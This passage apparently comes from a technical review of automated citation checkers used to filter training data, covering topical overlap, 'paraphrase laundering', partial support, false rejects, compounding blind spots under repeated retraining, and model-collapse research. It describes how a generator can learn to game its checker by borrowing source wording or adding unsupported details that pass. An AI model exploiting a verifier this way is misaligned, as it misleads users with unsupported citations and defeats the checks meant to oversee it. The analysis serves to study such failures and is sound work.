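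Word overlap also can't be used to distinguish support from contradiction. Goo and colleagues measured overlap on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with evidence, by dividing the number of distinct words the claim and evidence share by the number that appear in either. The average was almost the same for supporting evidence (0.064) as for refuting evidence (0.055).

A trained checker does better, but the topic still seems to influence it. AttrScore-3B, a 3-billion-parameter checker from Yue and colleagues, gave supporting evidence in SciFact an average score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and refuting evidence 0.50. Wrong passages from the research papers in the other dataset scored only 0.20. The two datasets differ in other ways, so topic may not explain the whole gap between 0.20 and 0.50.

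This gap matters when a developer sets the score a citation needs to pass. Goo and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 90% of the wrong passages in the research papers. The same threshold caught only 37% of the refuted claims in SciFact. A threshold high enough to catch 90% of those would have flagged about 46% of all citations in the answers they audited. In a citation loop with a search engine, most wrong citations are probably on topic too, because the search returns passages about the question. So a checker's success at spotting unrelated passages is a poor guide to how well it will work in the loop.

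*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested frontier models on legal citations and found that these newer models also mistake a shared topic for support. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six language models judged 624 pairs of claims and citations, assessing separately whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They disagreed on 378 judgements, 263 of which were about relevance. The most common reason was that the source was on the right topic but factually wrong.

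A generator could easily learn to get unsupported sentences accepted by reusing the cited passage's names and technical terms, since this takes no understanding of the passage. But well-supported sentences reuse those terms too, so a rise in shared vocabulary during training would not by itself show that citations had gotten worse.

### Paraphrase laundering

Consider three versions of one claim, all citing passage B:

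1. Harrison made nearly all of the album in India [B].
2. Harrison recorded nearly all of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay [B].
3. George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay, with a little extra work in London [B].

Each version claims that nearly all the work took place in India, which passage B does not establish. But the wording gets closer to the passage each time, and the third version mentions both cities. If a checker rejects the first version and accepts the third, the rewording has laundered the claim. "Paraphrase laundering" isn't an established term in the literature. It refers to a process of rewording, while topical overlap and partial support describe how one passage relates to one statement, so a laundered statement can also be an example of either.

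Most rewording is harmless, and a system that could only copy its sources would be of little use. But harmful changes can be just as small as harmless ones. An invented passage might read, "A 1969 survey suggests that about a third of London's record buyers had heard the album."

| Change | Statement | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | According to a 1969 survey, roughly one in three record buyers in London had probably heard the album. | Yes |
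| Dropped hedge | In 1969, about a third of London's record buyers had heard the album. | No |
| Changed scope | A 1969 survey suggests that about a third of British record buyers had heard the album. | No |
| Altered number | A 1969 survey suggests that about half of London's record buyers had heard the album. | No |
| Altered date | A 1968 survey suggests that about a third of London's record buyers had heard the album. | No |

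The harmless version changes more words than any of the others. A checker that measures similarity of wording would therefore get this table backwards.

Checkers have wrongly accepted each kind of harmful change. In an example from AttributionBench, the source describes a man who "seems to have been" a party leader and fell out of favour with the regime. The statement called him an important party member who became a traitor, and GPT-3.5 accepted it. Yue and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in an answer that said people in the early 1800s generally believed ketchup could treat various illnesses. The source reported only one doctor's views on tomatoes and his recipes for ketchup pills, but GPT-4 accepted the answer. GPT-4 also accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the source gave $132,147, explaining that the two figures were very close.

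Contradictions were GPT-4's main weakness in that study. On answers from Bing, its F1 score was 45.0 for contradictory statements, compared with 87.3 for supported statements and 89.6 for statements the source neither confirmed nor refuted. When it missed a contradiction, it most often labelled the statement as supported.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. But *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites recent work in which language models used as judges kept the same verdict after edits that should have changed it, and in which citation judges accepted claims that the passage did not warrant. Explicit instructions may help. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) gave its judges a separate criterion for overstated claims. Out of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 then flagged 12 that a human annotator had considered supported. The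 paper attributes this to the model applying the criterion more strictly than the annotator did.

These tests all use fixed wordings, and none rewrites a statement until a checker accepts it. They therefore show that the final step of laundering can succeed, but not how often a retraining loop would reach that point. There is indirect evidence that checkers give higher scores to wording that is closer to the source. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) used SummaC, which uses an NLI model to score whether a summary agrees with its source. SummaC consistently scored summaries made of copied sentences above paraphrased ones. A copied sentence exactly matches one source sentence, while the support for a paraphrase is often spread over several.

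A citation checker's preference for copied text is reasonable up to a point, since copying rarely introduces errors. It becomes a problem if the checker also scores unsupported statements higher when they borrow the source's wording. B and colleagues didn't separate supported from unsupported sentences in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

A generator might also learn to use phrases that raise a score without copying the source's wording. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes how to test for this by adding a phrase with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to a summary and checking whether its score goes up.

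Laundering does not require information about how the checker works. A generator only has to produce several versions of a claim, and the gate keeps whichever version passes. In a 2024 paper on Chinese search results, Deng, Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier data filter for a related reason. The filter kept training examples by ROUGE score, which counts shared words and phrases, so it selected for similar wording instead of logical support.

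### Partial support

Now suppose an answer adds a detail to what passage B establishes:

> George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music* in London and Bombay over three months [B].

The passage supports the two places but not the three months. TRUE should output 0, the same as for a passage about an unrelated album. If it fails to detect that the three months are unsupported, it outputs 1, the same as for a fully supported sentence. Neither output indicates that most of the sentence is supported and only the three months should be removed, so the training procedure doesn't get that information.

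The yes-or-no format can also lead a checker to reject useful citations when a sentence draws on more than one source. ALCE checks a sentence's passages together, but a checker that looked at one passage at a time would reject both citations for the earlier sentence about Harrison's age and the film soundtrack.

Deng and colleagues, in *WebCiteS* (2024), split each sentence into smaller claims and checked every claim separately. They compared the resulting citations with those that human annotators had added to summaries of Chinese search results. Splitting raised the share of human citations that the checker found from 74.5% to 82.3%, while the share of the checker's own citations that matched human ones stayed at 77.7%. Splitting therefore recovered good citations that the checker had missed, but it didn't make the accepted citations more reliable.

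Splitting sentences into claims requires a second model, and it roughly doubles the number of checks, since that model produced about 1.9 claims per sentence. The splitter can also lose content. In about 8% of sentences, the claims together no longer entailed the original. For instance, a splitter could turn "George Harrison recorded most of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay" into "George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music*" and "Some of the recording took place in Bombay". Passage B supports both claims, but only because the splitter dropped "most".

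A checker's errors also depend on how the developer combines its verdicts on the whole sentence and on each claim. Deng and colleagues' checker passes a sentence if the cited sources entail either the whole sentence or all of its claims, so long as none of them contradicts it. Splitting the sentence into claims can therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse. A stricter rule would require every claim to pass and ignore the verdict on the whole sentence. Under that rule, if the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it would reject about 19% of fully supported sentences with four claims.

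Another option is to give the checker a third label. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) had GPT-4o choose between full, partial and no support. By 2026, language models could recognise partial support, at least for short quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a model on clinical claims, each paired with a verbatim quote as evidence. The model labelled 30 pairs as partially supported. One human annotator agreed on 26 of them and another on 25, and both considered the rest fully supported.

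A generator could learn to exploit a checker that misses small additions. Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors on AttributionBench and attributed 66% of them to insensitivity to fine details. Among the false accepts caused by this insensitivity, GPT-3.5 had overlooked a detail in the statement in 43% and drawn a wrong inference from the source in 41%. An overlooked detail such as "over three months" makes an answer look more informative, and the checker doesn't penalize the generator for adding it.

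### Good statements that checkers reject

Human raters found more support in START's answers than TRUE did. A likely reason is that TRUE wrongly rejects some supported statements. It rejected 36% of those in LFQA, whose how and why questions resemble the ones in START's training data.

The most detailed evidence comes from *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), for which experts in 32 fields wrote questions and then judged cited answers to them. The experts agreed that 88% of the statements accepted by the checker TRUE had full support. But TRUE accepted only 38% of the statements the experts considered fully supported. These rates depended on how the system produced its citations.

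| System | Accepted statements that experts considered supported | Supported statements that TRUE accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing from Google results | 86% | 74% |
| Bing Chat | 97% | 26% |
| GPT-4, with Google results added afterwards | 87% | 17% |
| All six systems | 88% | 38% |

A citation loop is most like the first row, because its model writes from documents it is given. The overall figure of 38% is therefore probably too high for a loop, though TRUE still rejected about a quarter of the good statements in that row.

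The 88% also depends on how many of the statements have support in the first place. In AttributionBench's sample from the same dataset, half the statements are unsupported, and the share of accepted statements with full support works out at only 56%. The two studies may also have handled long sources differently.

Malaviya and colleagues describe two kinds of good statement that TRUE rejects. The first kind depends on *background knowledge*. One answer recommended adding an alkaline compound, such as baking soda or calcium carbonate, to raise the pH of water. The source explained that alkalis raise pH and named baking soda, but it didn't mention calcium carbonate. An expert who knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali accepted the statement, but TRUE rejected it because the text didn't contain every part of it.

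Other sentences depend on *synthesis*, or combining sources. One answer listed several signs of fetal death visible on an X-ray, citing one source for gas in the fetus and another for Deuel's halo sign. The expert judged that the two sources together supported the sentence, but TRUE rejected it.

A third kind requires inference from what the source states. Among the AttributionBench statements that GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected because of insensitivity to detail, 39% were cases where it failed to make a summary or inference that Li and colleagues thought could be very easy for a person. The sentence about Harrison's age is an example. Even simple rephrasing can cause errors. In the HANS experiment described above, BERT got every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" wrong, although the second sentence follows from the first. It had trained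 on many examples where high word overlap did not mean entailment, so it may have learned to discount overlap too much.

Some false rejects depend on what the checker is shown. Goo and colleagues found that cutting a passage off after a fixed length raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold, because the supporting sentence may come after the cutoff. Adding context can also cause false rejects. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the user's question along with the statement and source, the model sometimes rejected a well-supported statement because the source didn't answer the question precisely.

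It isn't always clear that the checker is wrong. Li and colleagues traced about 27% of GPT-3.5's errors to differences in what the model and the human annotators could see. The annotators had often read the whole web page, while the model got only an excerpt. In one example, the statement is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, and the excerpt describes a possible appearance in 2026 as coming 24 years after Ireland's last one. Li and colleagues think the excerpt alone can't support the statement, but a reader who recognises the tournament could work out the year by subtraction. Expertise has a similar effect. B and colleagues found that cybersecurity experts judged summaries of security reports to be fully supported more often than analysts without that background.

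Training a checker on suitable examples can remove many false rejects. After Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned TRUE on part of their expert data, it accepted 91% of the supported statements instead of 38%. The share of accepted statements that were fully supported fell from 88% to 82%. Because the checker now accepts far more statements overall, it would let through about 20 unsupported statements for every 100 supported ones in the data, up from about 5.

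False rejects matter for training because they fall mostly on statements that require inference or synthesis. If a checker rejects these but accepts close paraphrase, the model gets more examples of close paraphrase to learn from. *CiteGuard* (2025) warns more generally that filtering training data with an unreliable language model could limit the performance of the model trained on that data.

### Strict and lenient checkers in 2026

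Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on the same 208 pairs from SciFact. The checkers differed greatly in whether their errors were mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% |

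Much of this difference reflects how strict each checker is, rather than how well it separates supported claims from unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI also output a continuous score, and Goo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well the three checkers' scores separated the two kinds of claim. The prompt also affects strictness. On a separate set of 802 pairs, AttrScore-3B accepted 52% of unsupported claims with one prompt and 28% with another, while its false rejects rose from 6% to 13%. Li and colleagues had already found that stricter prompts for GPT-3.5 mostly replaced false accepts with false rejects.

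The checkers also differ in which citations they flag. On 300 citations from real system outputs, one checker accepted between 60% and 80% of those that another flagged. The measured rate of unsupported citations in the same set of answers ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker.

Other comparisons from 2026 found mixed results for current language models as checkers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed on whether citations fully supported a claim for only 69% of claims in long research answers. In 85% of the disagreements, the model rated the claim fully supported and the researchers didn't, so the model was too lenient on about a quarter of all claims. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

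The clinical test in *Verifiable by Construction* had the opposite result. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of the model's "fully supported" labels, and in nearly all disagreements the model had been too strict. With only 30 such labels, the true rate of false accepts could be as high as about 10%. The evidence in this test was also a short quote, which is easier to check than a set of web pages.

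Legal answers fall somewhere in between. *GANDR* (2026) compared a checker with two law-trained annotators on 131 claims on which the annotators agreed. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims the annotators found partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited, and 80.2% of its flags were right. But the checker had already flagged about three-quarters of the sample. In ordinary answers, where most claims would pass, it would probably miss a larger share of the bad claims.

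*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight language models on its 624 pairs and found no statistically distinguishable difference in how well they judged factual support, so using a larger model would not obviously reduce these errors.

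## How repeated filtering changes the mix of citations

Whether a blind spot grows or shrinks over several rounds depends on how often the checker accepts citations that fall in it compared with good ones. A small calculation shows how this works, using illustrative shares and acceptance rates rather than figures from a real citation loop.

### One round of filtering

Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations, of which 600 support their statements. Another 100 belong to a blind spot, such as sentences that add a small unsupported detail like "over three months". The other 300 are errors that the checker usually detects. If the checker accepts 80% of the supported citations, 95% of the blind-spot citations and 10% of the detectable errors, the numbers that pass are

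$$480 + 95 + 30 = 605$$

Supported citations now make up 480 of 605, or 79.3%. This is the precision of the admitted data.

The simplest assumption about training is that the retrained model reproduces the exact mix in its training data. The next round then starts with 79.3% supported citations. In general, if type $i$ has share $x_i$ and acceptance rate $a_i$, its next share is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i a_i}{\sum_j x_j a_j}$$

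After filtering, each citation type's new share is its old share times the checker's acceptance rate for that type, divided by the sum of these products over all types, which is the overall pass rate. A type's share therefore rises if the checker accepts it more often than the average citation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula of the same form for models retrained on outputs that users have picked.

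To compare a type with supported citations (written $s$), divide one formula by the other:

$$\frac{x_i'}{x_s'} = \frac{x_i}{x_s} \cdot \frac{a_i}{a_s}$$

A type of bad citation becomes more common relative to supported citations only if the checker accepts it at a higher rate than supported ones, so a false-accept rate above zero is not enough.

False rejections also affect the mix, because a type of unsupported citation becomes more common relative to supported ones if the checker accepts it at a higher rate. This couldn't happen if the checker accepted every supported citation. But on the ExpertQA statements in AttributionBench, TRUE rejected 55% of the supported ones, so any kind of unsupported statement that it accepted more than 45% of the time would become more common relative to them.

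If the acceptance rates stay the same, the ratio changes by the same factor every round, so even a small advantage compounds. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of repeated generation, checking and retraining.

### A blind spot that grows and one that shrinks

With the same acceptance rates, the mix changes over three rounds as follows. The last two rows describe the checker's verdicts on the model's output at each stage. The blind-spot rate is the fraction of all unsupported citations that the checker accepts, including the few detectable errors that it misses.

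| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60.0% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| Blind-spot citations | 10.0% | 15.7% | 18.9% | 21.8% |
| Detectable errors | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Pass rate | 60.5% | 78.9% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Blind-spot rate | 31.3% | 74.6% | 92.3% | 94.7% |

At first, filtering works well because it removes detectable errors, which raises the share of all other citations. By round 3 almost no detectable errors are left, and blind-spot citations gain share at the expense of supported ones, so true support falls while the pass rate keeps rising. If the loop continued, blind-spot citations would outnumber supported ones after 11 rounds, when the pass rate would be about 88%.

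The pass rate can't fall in this calculation. If $\bar a$ is the current pass rate and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the acceptance rates, weighted by each type's share, the next pass rate is

$$\bar a' = \bar a + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar a}$$

The variance in acceptance rates across citation types is never negative, so the pass rate rises until the checker accepts all the remaining types equally often. This happens whether or not the citations improve.

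The checker's initial average error rates would not have predicted the decline. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker and only two classes of answer, right and wrong. In its model, wrong answers die out if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. At the start of the example, the checker accepts 80% of supported citations and 31% of unsupported ones. Treating all unsupported citations as one type would predict that true support rises to 96% after three rounds, instead of the 78% in the table.

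The prediction fails because 31% is an average over two very different types of error. As the detectable errors disappear, the average moves towards the 95% for blind-spot citations. It exceeds 80% after round 2, so support then falls. Rad and colleagues allow for this, noting that if the checker's error rates shift, their condition gives only the current direction of learning.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes loops of this kind as selection that removes detectable errors and keeps undetectable ones, and it defines the blind-spot rate separately for each round. Some evidence from outside citation training suggests that this rate can rise a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on unreliable checkers, cites a case where a checker accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. A change in the mix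 of errors could produce this pattern, although the stronger model's mistakes may also have been harder to spot for other reasons.

Now suppose the checker accepts only 60% of blind-spot citations, with everything else as before.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60.0% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Blind-spot citations | 10.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
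| Pass rate | 57.0% | 74.2% | 77.8% | 78.6% |

The blind-spot share rises once, because 60% is slightly above the initial pass rate of 57%. It then falls, because the pass rate is well above 60% once most of the detectable errors are gone. A checker that misses more than half the citations in its blind spot can therefore still improve the model. The blind-spot rate also rises, from 22.5% to 59%, so a rise in that rate doesn't by itself mean that citations are getting worse.

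An experiment on arithmetic roughly fits this rule. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that training was ruined when the checker always accepted certain faulty answers, but was little affected when it accepted them half the time.

### Gates that judge the whole answer

A gate like START's, which requires every statement to pass, can greatly increase a blind spot's advantage. Suppose each answer has five statements, all of the same type, and the checker judges them independently. An answer made up of supported statements passes with probability $0.80^5$, or about 33%, while one made up of blind-spot statements passes with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The advantage per round is now

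$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^5 \approx 2.4$$

With the same starting mix as before, the share of citations that truly support their claims rises from 60.0% to 71.8%, then falls to 51.8% and then to 31.3%. Meanwhile, the pass rate rises from 27% to 63%.

This is an extreme case. If the types are instead scattered at random among the answers, the strict gate still rejects many more answers, but the statements in the accepted ones have exactly the same mix as when each citation is checked separately, which is given by the first formula. The gate is more harmful when errors cluster, for instance if a model that drops one hedge in an answer tends to drop the others too.

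The checker's verdicts may not be independent either. If it tends to accept or reject an answer's statements together, the advantage is between 1.2 and 2.4. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, a checker's mistakes on several answers to the same problem tended to occur together. This may be partly because some problems are harder than others.

### Choosing among the accepted answers

Huang and colleagues rank the accepted answers mainly by how many claims from the reference answer they cover, which can favour partly supported claims. Suppose the reference answer is that George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music* in London and Bombay over three months, but the cited passage includes only the two cities. An answer that gives only the cities covers two of the three claims. An answer that adds "over three months" covers all three, and it ranks higher if the checker misses the unsupported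 addition.

The additional claim may carry little penalty for the model, because START's gate checks statements while its coverage score counts claims. Adding "over three months" to an existing sentence therefore improves coverage without adding a check. If the duration were in a separate sentence, that sentence would have to pass by itself, and the checker would be more likely to detect that the passage doesn't mention it.

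Ranking can do more damage than the gate. In the first example, the gate raises the blind-spot share from 10% to 15.7% in one round. Suppose each question has four accepted answers, each of a single type, and those with a blind-spot error always cover the most claims. The ranking picks a faulty answer whenever at least one of the four is faulty, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.157)^4 \approx 0.50$$

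Faulty answers would then make up about half of the next training set. Sampling fewer answers limits this effect. Ferbach and colleagues show that choosing one of $K$ samples multiplies the share of any kind of sample by at most $K$.

START's synthetic documents usually contain the reference answer's claims, which probably makes the effect smaller. The conflict would be more common with real documents, which might not contain all of those claims. Ranking by coverage can also help by favouring well-supported answers that combine several passages.

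Sampling many answers per question causes another problem on hard questions, where good answers are rare and false accepts make up a larger share of the answers that pass. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the checker accepted an answer, and human experts judged a sample of the accepted answers. The share of false accepts was 28% for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight.

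The same arithmetic applies to START's run without warm-up, where only 3.24% of answers passed the gate in round 1. If the gate had wrongly passed just 1% of the faulty answers, about 30% of the accepted answers would have been faulty. The 1% is illustrative, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the gate accepted faulty answers, but the example shows that a low pass rate doesn't prove a gate is strict and reliable.

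### How the loop loses good citations

The 80% acceptance rate for supported citations can also hide a difference between types. Suppose the 60% of citations that are supported consist of 45% direct citations, which stay close to a single passage, and 15% that need synthesis. If the checker accepts 90% of the direct citations and 50% of the synthesis, the average is still 80%. With the other rates as in the first example, the mix changes like this:

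| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 45.0% | 66.9% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Synthesis | 15.0% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| All supported | 60.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.1% |

Synthesis citations lose more than two thirds of their share, although all of them are sound. Total support hardly changes after round 1, so even a perfect human audit of support would miss this loss unless the auditors also recorded each citation's type.

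Malaviya and colleagues didn't measure a separate acceptance rate for synthesis that one could use in the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite measured rates from another task, in which a checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

False rejects are less harmful when the rejected answers resemble the accepted ones. In a programming experiment, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) withheld three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem from the training data and found almost no effect on the model's later success rate. The remaining solutions could substitute for the withheld ones. A direct citation can't substitute for a synthesis of two passages, because it doesn't show the model how to combine them.

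### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each type separately, but training on one type can change how often a model produces another. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text and make up the output, rather than simply adding the word to its usual answers. Similarly, a citation model rewarded for "over three months" might start adding unsupported places and numbers. Generalization could also help, if thousands of well-supported sentences teach the model to avoid adding details altogether.

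The formula also cannot introduce a new type of citation, since a share of zero stays at zero. A real model can produce wordings that were absent from its training data, which is how paraphrase laundering could begin. The formula keeps each acceptance rate fixed, but the checker may accept a larger fraction of the blind-spot citations if those wordings move closer to the cited passages. The formula describes only training on accepted answers, so DPO can change the mix by more than the formula predicts.

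Data from outside the loop can stop a blind spot from growing. In the first example, once nearly all citations are supported, filtering multiplies the blind-spot share by about 1.19 each round. If a fraction $m$ of the training set instead consists of citations known to be supported, the share shrinks when

$$(1 - m) \times \frac{0.95}{0.80} < 1$$

This requires $m$ to be more than about 16%. At 10%, the blind-spot share would level off at about 37% instead of becoming dominant. For the five-statement gate, the extreme case, the requirement rises to about 58%. New questions alone would not have this effect, because the same model would still write the answers and the same checker would still filter them.

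Avestimehr and colleagues reach a related result for the case where each update pulls the model back towards a fixed starting distribution. This pull limits how far an advantage can accumulate, but does not remove errors the checker has already accepted. They say that their equations do not represent the full training of a neural network.

A real model has limited capacity and learns from a limited sample, so it will not reproduce its training mix exactly. In a set of 5,000 citations, a type with a 0.1% share appears five times on average, and chance can easily halve or double that. Even with more examples, a small model may learn to copy a passage more easily than to combine two. Synthesis could then disappear faster than the formula predicts, even if the checker accepted every instance.

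## What model-collapse research says about filtered retraining

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality or diversity when developers repeatedly train models on model-made data. Research on it began with the problem that rare kinds of answer can disappear by chance when a model learns from a limited sample of its own answers. The evidence comes from mathematical models and from experiments with stories, images and news summaries. None of these studies trained a model to cite, so their results apply to citation loops only by analogy.

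### Retraining without a checker

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied loops in which each model learns from the previous model's unfiltered output. In their simplest case, each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. If the set has $M$ items, a type with a share of $1/M$ appears once on average, but is absent about 37% of the time. It then can't return, because the next model gives it zero probability. Rare types tend to vanish first, and eventually only one type is left. The chance that a given type is the last one equals its original share, so the loop itself doesn't favour any type.

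Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare types early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. A model too simple to represent the data, or a training procedure that fails to find the best fit, can add to the error caused by chance.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on a collection of real text lowered the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that collection, the model then wrote the next 64, and the next model trained on these continuations. Perplexity rose again in models trained on generated text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits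 with tails of different colours. Degradation was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

### Keeping the earlier data

In those experiments, new data mostly replaced old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each round's output to it. They ran experiments and then, to explain the results, analysed a linear model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and generates new noisy data for the next fit. If $C$ is the expected error of the first fit, the error after $n$ fits is

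$$E_{\text{replace}} = C\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le C\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

After ten fits, the squared error is ten times the first fit's error if new data replaces old, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the noise added in round $i$ affects only $1/i$ of the data available at that point, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$.

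In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, error rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to them. When the models trained only on generated stories, using a larger set slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. Adding generated data to the old data worked less well for images of faces, where error still rose slowly and the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

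The upper limit depends on the noise being random, so that errors from different rounds partly cancel. A checker with a blind spot adds errors in the same direction every round. If each batch of generated data were shifted by the same amount $b$, the linear model would accumulate a total shift of

$$b\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This sum grows slowly but has no upper limit. In the earlier numerical example, accumulation would also slow the blind spot's growth without stopping it. If the developer kept the accepted answers from every round, blind-spot citations would make up about 18% of the total after three rounds instead of 22%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtered data to future work.

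### How a filter pulls the model towards the checker

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, added an imperfect checker to the linear model. The true relationship is

$$y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is random noise and $\theta^\star$ is a list of numbers that the model has to estimate. The first estimate comes from real data. In each round, the model generates new data from its current estimate, the checker accepts or rejects each data point, and the model makes its next estimate from the accepted points alone.

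The checker's beliefs about $\theta^\star$ form a ball, which contains every value within a distance $r$ of a centre $\theta_c$. Yi and colleagues assume that the truth is somewhere in the ball, though not necessarily at the centre. The distance from the centre to the truth is the checker's bias. The checker accepts a data point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise.

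In the simplest version, the model estimates only the mean of a set of measurements. Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the checker accepts any value between −1 and 2. A model that starts with the correct mean generates values around 0, and the checker rejects more of the low ones than the high ones. The accepted values average about 0.23, which becomes the next estimate. Two rounds later the estimate is 0.42. It keeps moving towards 0.5, the centre of the accepted range, and stops there because the checker then rejects equally many values on both sides.

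The general theorem states that the distance to the checker's centre shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise}, \qquad \rho < 1$$

Here $\hat\theta^k$ is the estimate after $k$ rounds. Apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the remaining gap, which makes the step a contraction. The noise disappears if the number of accepted points keeps growing. Without a checker, nothing pulls the estimate toward a particular value, and more data can only limit the noise. A stricter checker moves the estimate faster but doesn't change where it ends up. If the checker in the example accepted only values between −0.5 and 1.5, the estimate would close about 70% of the remaining gap each round instead of 45%.

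### Why early rounds can help and later ones harm

A biased checker can still improve a poor first estimate. Yi and colleagues split the error after one round of retraining into three parts: random variation in the generated data, which shrinks as the model generates more; random error left over from the first estimate, which filtering reduces; and the bias that the checker introduces. The round helps if it removes more random error than it adds bias.

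The table applies their one-dimensional formulas to a first estimate based on 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The checker accepts values within 1.5 of its centre, and the model generates unlimited data. Each cell gives the mean squared error divided by that of the first estimate.

| Distance from the checker's centre to the truth | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
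|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 25 |

With an unbiased checker, every round reduces the error. With a mildly biased one, the error falls at first and then rises, and it may end up below its starting value (as in the second row) or above it (as in the third). With a strongly biased checker, the error rises from the first round. Yi and colleagues consider the mildly biased case the most relevant in practice, since no real checker is perfect. A developer who measured the true error only after round 1 would see an improvement in both the second and third rows.

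The theorem requires the range of values the checker accepts to have both a lower and an upper bound. In the one-dimensional version, if the checker rejects only values that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without limit.

### Three experiments on filtered loops

Yi and colleagues first simulated the linear model for 60 rounds, with the amount of data growing from 100 to 5,500 points. With a biased checker, the estimate moved to the checker's centre instead of the true value, and a stricter checker made it move there faster. The result also held for two other shapes of accept region.

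Their second experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 real images and used another network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, as the checker. Each round, they retrained the generator on the 10% of its images of each digit that the checker rated most likely to be real. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality got much worse.

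This success depended on the checker having seen far more real images than the generator. With checkers trained on less data, performance plateaued earlier or declined. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

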